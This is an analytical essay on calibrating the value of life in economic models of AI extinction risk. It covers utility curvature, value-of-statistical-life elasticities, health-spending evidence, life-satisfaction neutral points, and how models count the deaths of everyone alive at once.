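In 2005, Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, pointed out that the usual estimates of γ and of the income elasticity can't both be right. If being alive is better than being dead, 1/v is positive, so the elasticity must be greater than γ. But most evidence from saving and attitudes to risk puts γ above 1, often around 2, while most estimates of the elasticity were well below 1. Adjusting the constant ū doesn't resolve the conflict, because raising it brings the elasticity down towards γ but never below it.

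Perhaps the low elasticities come from using the wrong measure of income. Aldy and Smyth (2014), in *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life*, simulated American lives in which wages and survival are uncertain and people choose how much to work and spend. They report that using several measures of income reconciles the widely varying elasticities in the literature. This makes sense, because a bonus raises a person's income but changes their VSL little.

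However, temporary income is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Temporary differences would have to make up more than 70% of the variation in measured income to turn a true elasticity of 2.2 into a measured 0.6. That might happen in a survey of individuals in a single year, but the large reviews mostly compare average incomes for groups of workers, and most temporary differences cancel out in those averages.

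Or perhaps γ is lower than most economists think. Jones mentions two studies, one by Annette Vissing-Jørgensen and Orazio Attanasio and the other by Jonathan Gruber, which found that people move spending between years readily enough to suggest a γ below 1. He also lists several careful studies that suggest the opposite. A γ of 0.4 would fit the American wage evidence, but it would remove the ceiling on flow utility, so a large enough rise in consumption could justify almost any risk of extinction.

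A third option is to stop using one number for both how fast VSL rises with consumption and how reluctant people are to move spending between years. In the simple version of Córdoba and Ripoll's preferences, VSL rises exactly in proportion to consumption, however strong that reluctance is. This removes most of the conflict, since an elasticity of 1 is near the middle of the published estimates. I find this option the most plausible of the three, but it means abandoning the formula that Jones and most other modellers of AI risk use.

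### Health spending in Hall and Jones's model

Hall and Jones wanted to explain why the share of resources Americans spent on health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their simplest model, a planner divides each person's income between consumption, c, and health spending, h, which buys years of life, x. The planner chooses the division to maximize x · u(c).

Write η for the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1%. If the planner moves a small sum Δ from consumption to health, life lengthens by a fraction η × Δ/h, while flow utility falls by a fraction (1/v) × Δ/c. At the best split the two are equal, so

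h/c = η × v.

Health spending relative to all other consumption should therefore equal the productivity of health care, η, multiplied by the life-year ratio, v. As people get richer, more consumption, such as a third car, adds little to a year of life, while an extra year is worth just as much as before. The ratio v therefore rises, and so does the health share, unless η falls faster than v rises. Without the constant, v would stay the same, and rising income alone would not justify spending a larger share on health.

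This gives a test of γ. Set v at 6 in 2000, when h/c was 0.18. Then η has to be about 0.03, which means that 1% more health spending adds eight or nine days to a life of 77 years. If we hold η at that level and use Hall and Jones's figures for income, which roughly tripled between 1950 and 2000 and then grows by 2.31% a year, the formula gives the best health share in other years:

| Curvature | Health share in 1950 | Health share in 2050 |
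|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 13% | 18% |
| γ = 1.5 | 7.6% | 25.5% |
| γ = 2 | 4.3% | 33% |
| γ = 3 | 1.1% | 45% |

The actual share in 1950 was 5.2%, and matching it requires a γ of about 1.8. With a γ of 0.4, the value that fits the American wage elasticities, the share would have fallen from about 25% in 1950 to 15% in 2000.

In a 2004 version of their paper, Hall and Jones did a similar calculation without using a VSL as an input. They assumed that Americans had spent the right amount on health in both 1950 and 2000, and solved for the γ and the constant that would make this true. They got a γ of 1.71 and a VSL of $8.1 million for 2000. The VSL is close to estimates from wage data, even though they used no wage data. Their results imply a life-year ratio of about 4.2.

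The agreement is partly luck, because the ratio depends on η. Hall and Jones credited the whole rise in life expectancy to health spending and better medical technology. If a third of the rise came from other causes, such as less smoking, η would be a third lower and the ratio would be about 6.2. The health data determine only the product of η and v, so we can learn more from them about γ than about ū.

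The 2004 figures also imply that the VSL grew more than tenfold between 1950 and 2000. With Costa and Kahn's elasticities, the same growth in income would have raised it only six- or sevenfold.

The published version is more realistic because it divides the population into 20 age groups and estimates how each group's death rate responds to spending. Hall and Jones assume that medical technology and spending together caused two thirds of the fall in death rates, and that education, cleaner air and other changes caused the rest. The main simulation uses a γ of 2 and applies the $3 million VSL to people in their late thirties.

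In most of their simulations, the best health share passes 30% by 2050, and the full range is 23% to 45%. With γ close to 1, the share falls over time, because extra spending does less and less for older patients and the life-year ratio rises too slowly to make up for it.

They also estimated how much it cost to save a life through health care. For people in their early forties, the cost rose from $160,000 in 1950 to $1.9 million in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. It grew 4.9% a year, about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of about 2 if health spending was at the right level throughout. But saving a year of life for people in their early fifties cost only $39,000 in 2000, far less than the $250,000 that a year of life is worth in Jones's calibration. Either Americans were spending much too little on health, or the model overstates how much medicine reduces deaths.

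In a research summary also called *Life and growth*, Jones put US health spending at more than 17% of GDP and the baseline forecast for 2050 at 33%. The share rose by about 10 percentage points in the second half of the twentieth century. It would have to rise by almost 18 points in the first half of this century to meet the forecast.

### Insurance, technology and prices

Health spending may have risen for reasons that have nothing to do with the value of life. An insured patient pays only part of the cost of her care, so she may accept treatments that are worth less to her than they cost. Hall and Jones agree that insurance distorts American spending, but they point out that the health share has risen in almost every advanced country, however it pays for care. Jones adds that it rose in all 16 OECD countries with figures for both 1971 and 2010. This reply is only partly convincing, because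 in most of these countries governments or insurers pay the bulk of the bill.

Many health economists blame new technology for the rise in health spending. Hall and Jones answer that nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and that companies develop such treatments because people are willing to pay for them. In their 2004 model, better technology makes people live longer without changing η, so it doesn't affect the best share of income to spend on health.

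Rising prices are a more serious alternative explanation for the growing health share. If care becomes more expensive and people still want about as much of it, the share goes up even if nobody values life more. In Jones's figures for 1950 to 2009, health spending per person grows 2.8 percentage points a year faster than other consumption when he adjusts both for general inflation, but only about one point faster when he uses the official price index for each. Based on the official indexes, higher prices account for more than 60% of the relative growth in health spending.

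Jones doesn't trust those indices because they miss improvements in quality. The indices imply that health workers became less productive during decades of medical progress. A study that allowed for quality found that the inflation-adjusted price of heart attack treatment fell by 1.1% a year between 1983 and 1994. Jones is probably right that the official figures overstate the role of prices, though a few case studies can't show by how much.

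The most direct evidence against Hall and Jones comes from Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, who estimated how hospital spending responds to income. They used changes in the price of oil, which affect incomes more in some parts of the southern United States than in others, for reasons unrelated to anyone's health. Jones reports that they found an elasticity of 0.7. If that applied to all health spending over the long run, rising incomes alone would have reduced the health share from 5.2% in 1950 to under 4% in 2000.

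Jones objects that the oil-price changes were temporary and local. A family that expects a boom to end has little reason to change how much it spends on health, and a boom in one county won't change which insurance contracts are available. Both points are fair, and they mean we can't infer from the study how a permanently richer country would behave. But that doesn't make the study evidence for an elasticity above 1.

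Studies of individuals have the same difficulty. Within the United States, health spending rises much less than proportionally with income, and Hall and Jones again suggest that insurance hides the effect. They support their view with one informal observation, that better-paid desk workers seem to exercise more even though their time is worth more.

If income caused only half of the rise in the health share between 1950 and 2000, γ in the simple model should be about 1.2 instead of 1.8. Log utility would be right if income caused about a quarter of the rise.

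### Why a richer society might stop taking risks

In *Life and Growth*, Jones applied the same mechanism to dangerous innovation. In what he calls the "Russian roulette" model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research raises consumption by a proportion g if it succeeds, but with a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. Since death has a utility of zero, research is worthwhile if

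(1 − π) · u(c(1+g)) > u(c).

For small gains, this is approximately

g > [π/(1−π)] × v(c).

The life-year ratio therefore determines how much risk a given gain can justify. With γ = 2 and a ratio of 6, a 2% gain in consumption justifies a risk of death of up to about 1 in 300. If people were ten times richer, the ratio would be 69 and the same gain would justify a risk of only about 1 in 3,500. With log utility, the same gain at that higher income would justify a risk of about 1 in 420.

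If each discovery brings the same gain and the same danger, a society with γ of 1 or more eventually becomes so rich that it stops doing research. With γ below 1 and no constant, the life-year ratio never changes, so a society that finds research worthwhile once will always find it worthwhile.

In Jones's fuller model, scientists can work either on consumer goods or on ways to save lives. As people get richer, each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, at a speed that depends on γ − 1. But as life-saving technology improves, there are fewer deaths left to prevent. The speed of that decline depends on β, the percentage by which the death rate falls when life-saving spending rises by 1%.

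If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life rises fast enough with income that scientists and workers keep moving into life-saving. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than it could. In Jones's examples, it grows at between 33% and 79% of the feasible rate. GDP growth doesn't slow in the long run, because GDP includes life-saving goods as well as consumption.

Jones's rough estimate of β is 0.29, so the threshold for γ is about 1.3. Research has shifted toward health, which is consistent with a γ above that threshold. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, and the share of US patents for medical equipment and drugs rose from 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. But as Jones acknowledges, researchers may have turned to health because health spending was growing for other reasons. So these figures add little independent evidence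 about γ.

### Which values survive

A γ of 3 fails both tests. It predicts an income elasticity of 3.2, well above every estimate in the table, and a health share of about 1% in 1950. A γ of 0.4 fits the American wage studies and the surveys from richer countries, but it predicts a large fall in health spending, which actually rose a lot.

A γ between about 1.2 and 1.8 does best on the two tests. This range covers Costa and Kahn's estimates, and it fits the history of health spending if rising incomes caused at least half of the increase. The usual value of 2 fits the health data nearly as well but requires an income elasticity near the top of the published range. Log utility's elasticity of 1.2 is a reasonable compromise between the low and high estimates, but insurance, technology and prices would then have to explain most of the rise in health spending.

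With a life-year ratio of 6, the constant is 11 if γ is 1.2, 8 if γ is 1.5, and 7.25 if γ is 1.8. Unlimited consumption would then raise an American's flow utility by 83%, 33% or 21%, respectively. The ratio of 6 still depends on the VSL, because neither test measures it well. The historical evidence also covers little more than a tripling of income, while some models of AI have consumption rising tenfold or without limit.

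## Setting the zero point from life-satisfaction data

An economist can ask people how good their lives are instead of inferring the life-year ratio from what they pay for safety. Many surveys ask people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The British average was 7.51 in 2025, according to the World Wellbeing Movement's *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (2026).

To turn this score into a utility level, an economist has to know which score is as good as being dead. Researchers call this score the neutral point, N. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, show how strongly the value of saving a life depends on it. Suppose a treatment saves a woman's life, and she lives another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7. If N is 5, she gains 2 points each year, or 60 in total. If N is 2, she gains 150 in total, which makes the treatment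 worth two and a half times as much.

### From a satisfaction score to a life-year ratio

The conversion also needs to know how much satisfaction money buys. Write k for the number of points by which satisfaction rises when log consumption rises by one, which means that consumption grows about 2.7-fold. If today's consumption is 1 and today's satisfaction is S, satisfaction at consumption c is S + k log c. Flow utility is the distance above the neutral point:

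u(c) = S − N + k log c.

One more unit of consumption adds k/c, so u′(c)c = k. The life-year ratio at today's consumption is therefore

v = (S − N)/k.

Dividing the utility function by k doesn't change any choices and leaves v + log c, which is log utility with a constant ū equal to v. A modeller who prefers a curvature of 2 can keep the same ratio and add 1 to the constant, as Jones did, but satisfaction would then no longer rise with the logarithm of consumption.

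If S = 7 and k = 0.8, a neutral point of 0 gives a ratio of about 8.8, a neutral point of 2 gives 6.3, and a neutral point of 5 gives 2.5. The ratio of 6.3 is almost the same as Jones's, even though it uses no data on risk. But if k is 0.35, a neutral point of 2 gives a ratio of about 14.

### Where people put the neutral point

Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates of the neutral point:

| What respondents judged | Sample | Neutral point |
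|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When their own life would stop being worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| How many years of life they would trade for a better life | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| When they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35 people, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
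| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| When they would be as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The estimates average 2.82, but they come from answers to different questions. Someone can be more dissatisfied than satisfied and still want to live. A "minimally acceptable" year could also mean a decent year rather than one barely better than death. Without the two highest estimates, the average falls to 1.9.

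A pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute shows how much the wording of the question matters. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, recruited 128 people in Britain online. They asked respondents where on the scale they would be if they were equally satisfied and dissatisfied with their lives, and 70% answered 5. They also asked 79 of the same people at what level of satisfaction their life would stop being worth living, leaving aside its effects on other people. Nearly half answered 0 and another fifth answered 1.

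The average of 1.26 may be too high because someone who thinks that even extreme dissatisfaction is better than death can't give a number below 0. But respondents may feel that it is wrong to call any life not worth living, or may imagine a bad spell that will pass, and either would make the average too low. Samuelsson and colleagues simplified the survey because many of the 24 people in an earlier trial gave nonsensical answers, including very high neutral points.

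The lowest estimate comes from a project in Ghana and Kenya by IDinsight, a research organisation. The project's main survey, which Redfern et al. describe, covered 1,820 people whose consumption averaged $329 a year. According to IDinsight's *Using people’s preferences and values to inform funding decisions*, respondents put more weight on saving lives, relative to giving people cash, than the charity evaluator GiveWell had assumed. Their average consumption is far below the $5,700 floor that Jones's calibration implies when γ is 2, yet they don't consider their lives worse than death.

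The largest survey, by Jamison and colleagues, is not yet published. Its respondents gave almost the same neutral point whether a policy prevented deaths or brought new people into existence. This gives some support to Adhami and colleagues' assumption that people would value a chance of being born in the same way as extra years of life. But the survey's scale mixed several definitions of wellbeing, as did the scale that the think-tank Rethink Priorities used for the estimates of 2.49 and 6.05.

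Choosing N without a survey is no easier. If N is 0, even a life of constant agony can't be worse than death, because nobody can score below 0. If N is 5, extending the lives of the many people who score below 5 would harm them.

### Trading years and skipping hours

Health economists can find the neutral point more indirectly, using a "time trade-off". A respondent might imagine living for ten years with a life satisfaction of 4, then say how many years of a very good life would be equally valuable. If she says six, a year at 4 is worth 0.6 of a very good year. The neutral point is the score at which she would be indifferent between living the ten years and dying now.

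Tessa Peasgood and colleagues used time trade-offs with 75 people in Britain and put the neutral point at about 2. The method makes respondents weigh two things they want against each other, which is closer to a real choice than naming a score. But the study is unpublished, and the UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) notes that respondents found very low satisfaction hard to imagine.

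The discussion paper nevertheless adopted a neutral point of 1, partly because only about 0.01% of people take their own lives while far more report a satisfaction of 2 or lower. The low suicide rate is weak evidence for a neutral point this low, because a person may think her life is worse than death and still be afraid to die, want to spare her family or hope that things will improve.

In another kind of study, researchers ask people about hours instead of whole lives. *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes one in which people were asked whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if the result would be the same. Someone making tea, for example, could skip to drinking it. People chose to skip 40% of their waking hours on average, according to the blog post *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022), whose author could not find the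 original study. Fast Company Middle East adds that bad experiences cancelled nearly 60% of the good ones, and that they outweighed the good ones for more than a tenth of participants.

The blog post's title is too strong, because people who would skip a queue want to reach the front sooner, not to be dead while they wait. The study also doesn't produce a score on the 0-to-10 scale, so it can't supply N. It does give a reason to be careful with neutral points, since someone who says her life is worth living may be thinking mostly of its best hours.

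### How much satisfaction does money buy?

The published values of k differ even more than the neutral points do. The table uses the values of k from the discussion paper and the British satisfaction score of 7.51. The row for k = 0.8 repeats the earlier illustration, and 0.8 is roughly the value that comparisons between rich and poor countries give.

| Evidence | k | v if N = 0 | v if N = 2 | v if N = 5 |
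|---|---|---|---|---|
| British people with different incomes | 0.1 to 0.2 | 38 to 75 | 28 to 55 | 13 to 25 |
| Swedish lottery winners, long run | 0.35 to 0.50 | 15 to 21 | 11 to 16 | 5 to 7 |
| Illustration | 0.8 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| British lottery winners, short run | 1.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| What British people would pay for more satisfaction | 1.96 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Raising the neutral point from 0 to 5 cuts the ratio to a third of its original size, while raising k from the lowest value in the table to the highest cuts it to about a twentieth.

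Comparisons of people with different incomes can overstate or understate how much income raises life satisfaction. Happier people tend to earn more, which inflates the estimate. But researchers usually compare people with similar health and living conditions, which leaves out some of what money buys and lowers the estimate. Income in a single year is also a poor measure of someone's usual standard of living, which lowers the estimate further.

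Lottery studies avoid some of these problems because the winners are random. The Swedish study measured the lasting effects of wins above $100,000. The British one, by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, used much smaller wins and measured their effects soon afterwards, before winners could get used to the money. The figure of 1.96 comes from a choice experiment, also run by Fujiwara, in which 282 people each made ten choices.

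The discussion paper favours high values of k, partly because low ones conflict with the government's existing valuations. With a k of 0.35, one point of life satisfaction for a year would be worth about £80,000, more than the roughly £70,000 the government assigns to a whole year of healthy life. This is a sensible objection for a government that needs consistent prices, but it makes the argument circular when the aim is to test the VSL against independent evidence.

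The same problem affects the official value of a point of satisfaction, which the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* puts at £13,000 a year, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower end is the official value of a healthy year, £70,158, divided by the 7 points between a healthy person's score of 8 and a neutral point of 1. The £70,158 comes from a British VSL survey, so multiplying the points by £10,000 to value a life-year would only restate the VSL evidence.

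The paper also objects that lottery winners don't choose between money and anything else, that their wins are much larger than the effects of most policies, and that long-run effects differ from what people would pay today. The last two points count in favour of using the Swedish study in a model of AI, because such a model deals with large and lasting increases in consumption.

Another way to judge k is to compare the effect of income on satisfaction with the effects of other life events. With a k of 1.96, halving someone's income would lower her satisfaction by about 1.4 points. The World Wellbeing Movement reports that losing a spouse or a job is associated with an average drop of 0.7 points. It is hard to believe that halving a person's income does twice as much lasting damage as the death of her husband. With a k of 0.35, the drop would be about a quarter of a point, which is more plausible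 as a long-run effect, though perhaps a little low.

Comparisons between countries give a higher k than comparisons within one because richer countries also tend to have better hospitals, cleaner water and more dependable courts. People in the same country share these regardless of salary. The right k for a model of AI depends on whether AI would improve such shared conditions as well as give people more to spend.

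Samuelsson and colleagues describe the "Easterlin paradox", the claim that richer people are more satisfied than poorer ones but countries don't become more satisfied as they grow richer over long periods. Taken literally, this means k is close to zero when everyone's income rises together. The life-year ratio would then be very large, and almost no amount of growth would compensate for a small risk to life.

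One explanation is that people care about how their income compares with their neighbours'. The official guidance acknowledges that its values ignore the harm one person's consumption can do to others through this comparison. The VSL has the same weakness, because a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay gets ahead of her neighbours, whereas AI might make them richer too. Another explanation is that people raise their standards as they get richer, so a 7 today describes a better life than a 7 did fifty years ago. If so, growth improves lives without raising the scores.

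### What the numbers on the scale mean

The conversion assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Fabian et al. (2024) set out the sceptics' objection that the answers don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. This matters because k measures steps near the top of the scale, while S − N counts all the steps down to the neutral point. If those steps are on average 1.5 times as large as the ones near 7.51, the ratio is also 1.5 times as large, and the 6.9 in the table would become 10.3.

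Some evidence suggests that the steps on the life-satisfaction scale are roughly equal. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, 56% of respondents said they treated them as equal. Respondents' ratings of their own height were close to linear, but their income scale was less even. On average, they put the 5 at about £33,000 a year and the 10 at about £177,000, though a few very high answers raised the second figure. If people also use wider steps at the top of the satisfaction scale, reported satisfaction flattens at high incomes partly because of how they use the scale.

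Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) tested the assumption much more widely. Their experiments suggest that people's use of such scales is only mildly uneven. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers and found that the sign of an effect usually holds, but the relative size of two effects often doesn't. The life-year ratio compares sizes, so this finding makes a precise figure harder to justify.

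The conversion also assumes that people use the scale in the same way. In the pilot, about a third of respondents took 10 to mean the most satisfied any human could possibly be, and 42% the most satisfied they themselves could become. The Unjournal's *Pivotal Questions Initiative* reports that a 2023 study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in how people use such scales. Questions with known answers, such as rating the size of a shape, helped reduce the resulting bias by roughly 30% to 50%.

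Some of these differences cancel out in the formula. If someone rates everything one point higher than other people do, their S and N are both one point too high, and the difference between them stays the same. But the errors cancel only if both numbers come from the same people. Subtracting a neutral point found in Ghana from a satisfaction score measured in Britain leaves in any difference between how Ghanaians and Britons use the scale.

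The scale's upper limit is also a problem. With a k of 1.96, the average Briton would reach 10 if her consumption rose about 3.6-fold, and more money could not raise her score after that. With a k of 0.35, her consumption would have to rise more than 1,200-fold. If 10 is the best possible life and N is 2, no amount of consumption could raise her flow utility by more than 45%. But people who became that rich might well change their idea of what a 10 means, so the limit may come from the questionnaire rather than from human wellbeing.

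Finally, the conversion assumes that the neutral point is the score at which death is no worse than living. Whether that score could be 5 depends on what makes a life good. Hedonists think that only happiness matters, so for them a life that is neither happy nor unhappy overall has no value to the person living it, and 5 is a natural neutral point on a happiness scale. Someone who thinks that a good life is one the person living it approves of can let people set their own neutral points. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two views may be compatible, because someone with a life satisfaction of 2 may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy overall.

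Others reject a neutral point because they think any life is better than none. In the online discussion of *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a reply to this objection suggests varying N to reflect the different views. That works for people who would set N at 0, but someone who thinks even the worst possible life is much better than death needs an N below 0, which no survey on this scale can measure.

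### Choices or answers?

The British government values a healthy year at £70,158, about 2.3 times the average British earnings of £30,673 that the discussion paper uses. With a neutral point of 2, Fujiwara's choice experiment gives a similar ratio of 2.8, but the Swedish lottery study gives 11 to 16. Jones's ratio for the United States, 6, lies between these.

With the British satisfaction score and a neutral point of 2, a ratio of 2.3 would require k to be about 2.4. Doubling someone's consumption would then raise her satisfaction by 1.7 points. Either the British VSL is too low, or people's payments for safety reflect something other than their later satisfaction. According to the official guidance, the two methods should be expected to disagree unless people make choices only to increase their own satisfaction.

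One objection to using choices is that they reflect how much people fear dying as well as how good their lives are. Suppose a quarter of Jones's $10 million reflects a dread of dying. Only $7.5 million would then measure the value of the years ahead, and the life-year ratio would fall from 6.25 to 4.7. A society deciding whether to risk extinction could reasonably take this dread into account. But everyone dies eventually, so avoiding extinction only postpones the experience of dying, and the calibration wrongly counts the dread as part of the value of every year of life.

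Fear of dying can't explain why the lottery study gives a ratio above 6, because removing it would widen the gap. A better explanation may be that people overestimate what money will do for them. A worker who expects a pay rise to make her much happier will accept a small risk of death to get it, even if she soon gets used to the money. Her VSL would then understate how good her life is compared with what she can buy. The discussion paper notes that people often mispredict their future wellbeing, though it still favours values based on what they would pay.

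Using about 700,000 observations from several countries, Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that people's ratings of their feelings predict what they later do, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. This partly answers the usual complaint that survey respondents lose nothing by misjudging their satisfaction, whereas a roofer who misjudges her willingness to risk a fall may die. Satisfaction scores therefore contain information, and the nearly straight line is weak evidence that the steps on the scale are equal. But this evidence supports S much more than N, because most people who answer a question about the neutral point have never lived anywhere near it.

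Satisfaction surveys also include people whom wage studies miss, and they don't depend on how well workers understand a 1-in-10,000 risk. These are good reasons to collect better data. But the survey method currently needs two uncertain numbers, and varying k alone across plausible values can change the ratio from about 3 to well above 10.

The VSL is therefore still the better basis for a central estimate, especially for a modeller who wants to respect the trade-offs people make. A modeller who cares more about how lives go has reason to try higher ratios as well. With the Swedish lottery results and a neutral point of 2, the constant for log utility would be 11 to 16 instead of 6, and the same rise in consumption would be worth much less relative to the lives at risk.

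## Counting extinction as the death of everyone alive at once

Wage data and satisfaction surveys both describe how much a person's life is worth to that person. A roofer who accepts a small risk of a fatal fall knows that everyone else will carry on if she dies. To value extinction, a modeller has to turn the roofer's attitude to that risk into a value for the death of everybody. Most of the economic models of AI risk do this with a hypothetical planner who values each person's life as much as that person does and adds up those values.

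### Why the size of the population drops out

In the simplest version of the 2023 model, Jones asks how long a society should run a dangerous AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, another year is worthwhile if

δ × (N/ρ) × v(c) < g × (N/ρ).

The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the extra consumption, both measured in years of consumption. N/ρ cancels, which leaves δ × v(c) < g. With a life-year ratio of 6 and growth of 10% a year, the planner starts the AI only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. This limit is the same for a village of a hundred people and a world of eight billion, and one person thinking only about herself would choose it too.

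Suppose 1,000 people each have a flow utility of 6. Plan A will certainly kill 100 of them, chosen by lot, while Plan B has a 10% chance of killing them all. Expected total utility is 5,400 a year under both plans, because Plan A leaves 900 people with a utility of 6 each and Plan B leaves a 90% chance of a total of 6,000. Each person also has a 10% chance of dying either way, so the planner is indifferent. Jones acknowledges that many people would not consider the two plans equally bad, and that their view could justify accepting less risk from AI.

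Adding up everyone's utility is a choice, and a planner who cared about average utility would judge the plans differently. She would see no loss under Plan A, because the survivors' average is still 6. Plan B might leave no survivors, and then there would be no average to calculate. Adhami and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary growth statistics, which measure consumption per person and so implicitly place no value on the number of lives.

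### Which people each model counts

The planner also has to decide whether to count people who haven't been born. In the fuller version of the 2023 model, Jones has people die at a rate m and new people arrive at a rate b. If flow utility stays at u, the total discounted utility is

- N × u / (ρ + m) for the people alive today, and
- N × u / (ρ + m − b) for them and everyone born later.

Births therefore have the same effect as a lower discount rate. Jones sets m at 1% and ρ − b at 1% but doesn't give ρ and b separately. If b is 1%, people alive today account for 33 of the 50 units of N × u that extinction would destroy, and future people account for the remaining third. If b is 2%, future people account for half.

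Leaving future people out changes the answer only modestly, because they would also enjoy the growth that AI brings. If AI makes consumption unlimited at once and the curvature is 2, Jones would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1%. Dropping everyone born later, with b at 1%, raises that limit to 8.6%.

Future people matter more when the question is how much to spend on safety, because they would benefit from the spending but wouldn't pay for it. In the 2025 model, Jones first counts only the remaining lives of people now alive, which he calls a "selfish" view. He then adds as many future people as there are present ones, and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. This triples the loss from extinction and raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

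Jones calls this degree of altruism "quite limited". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that humanity could have at least 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for each person alive today. If a planner counted them all without discounting, the eight billion people alive now would hardly affect the total.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner don't model individual births and deaths. Their planner maximizes

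∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × M(t) dt,

where C(t) is consumption and M(t) is the probability that humanity survives to time t. M(t) does the same job as the 40-year-old's chance of survival, S_t, in the formula for the VSL. The model in effect treats humanity as one person who could live for ever.

Growiec and Prettner also allow for late extinction, for example because an AI starts with good goals but can't correct them when circumstances change. With a discount rate of 1% and constant flow utility, extinction a century from now is 37% as bad as extinction today. A planner who counted only people alive now would value the loss at close to zero, since nearly all of them would already be dead.

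### Is a shared risk worse than many separate ones?

The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have studied how natural selection could make people more averse to shared risks than to separate ones. For example, the members of a species might each leave either one offspring or three, with equal probability. If each member's luck is separate, a large population doubles every generation and grows about a million-fold in 20 generations. If they all have the same luck, the population triples in good generations and stays the same in bad ones, so it grows only about 59,000-fold with ten of each. A lineage that avoids shared risks will usually end up with far more descendants, even though each member has the same odds in both cases.

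If people have inherited such an aversion, the wage data wouldn't reflect most of it, because most fatal accidents at work kill one person or a few. A planner using a model calibrated to those data would then accept too much risk of extinction. But natural selection favours having many descendants, which is different from having a good life, so the aversion's evolutionary origin doesn't show that the planner ought to share it.

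It is also unclear how many people have this attitude. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of whether people prefer many small accidents to one large accident with the same number of deaths, and found more evidence against this preference than for it. One possible reason is fairness, since separate gambles leave some people dead and others unharmed, while a shared gamble leaves either everyone alive or everyone dead.

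A planner who wanted to penalize shared risk could judge each outcome by the square root of total utility. She would then consider a 10% chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 19% of the population. But she would also prefer a plan that certainly kills 15% to one with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk of death would be 15% under the first plan and 10% under the second, so anyone who cared only about surviving would object to her choice. This is a serious drawback, and it suggests that correlation alone is a poor reason to treat extinction differently. A better reason would be that extinction destroys more than the lives of the people it kills.

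### What survivors would keep

Grief is a reason to think that extinction is less bad per death than a partial catastrophe. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors would mourn them, whereas extinction would leave no one to mourn. The additive models leave out grief, so they understate the harm of a partial catastrophe.

Jones's formula also leaves out the possibility that survivors would have more children and rebuild. Its population grows at a fixed rate whatever its size, so if a tenth of people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller too. A 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of people therefore remain equally bad in the formula, even when births count.

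Suppose instead that the survivors had enough extra children to make later generations as large as they would have been without the deaths. With the earlier figures of 33 and 50, the certain death of 10% of the population would reduce welfare by 3.3 units of N × u, and a 10% chance of extinction would reduce expected welfare by 5. The difference grows as the discount rate falls. It disappears if the planner counts only people now alive, because both losses are then 3.3.

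Many people also care about things they hope will outlast them, such as their children, their research or their language. Rosen's argument for setting the utility of death at zero assumed that utility after death is a fixed number, but extinction could lower it. Suppose Bea's flow utility counts as zero if she dies in an ordinary accident but as −2 if everyone dies, because her legacy is lost as well. In the earlier example where AI makes consumption unlimited overnight, the highest extinction risk she would accept falls from one in seven to one in nine. Her VSL would stay the same, because it reflects risks such as falling from a roof, which don't threaten her legacy.

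Part of this extra loss is already in the planner's total. Bea minds extinction partly because it would kill her children, but the planner counts their lives separately, so adding her concern for their survival would count them twice. The planner should add only losses that aren't already in some living person's utility, such as the end of a language or a science.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people do care about such losses. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Of these, only the pain is closely related to what a worker wants to avoid when she asks for higher pay for a dangerous job.

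### How people judge the last deaths

If these further losses are large, killing the last fifth of humanity should be much worse than killing any other fifth. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was, because the last deaths would also end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber 2019) tested this with samples of the British and American public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Other groups answered the same questions with one detail changed. The table shows how many agreed with Parfit.

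| What participants considered | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but if humanity survives, its future is long and far better than today | 77% | 67% |

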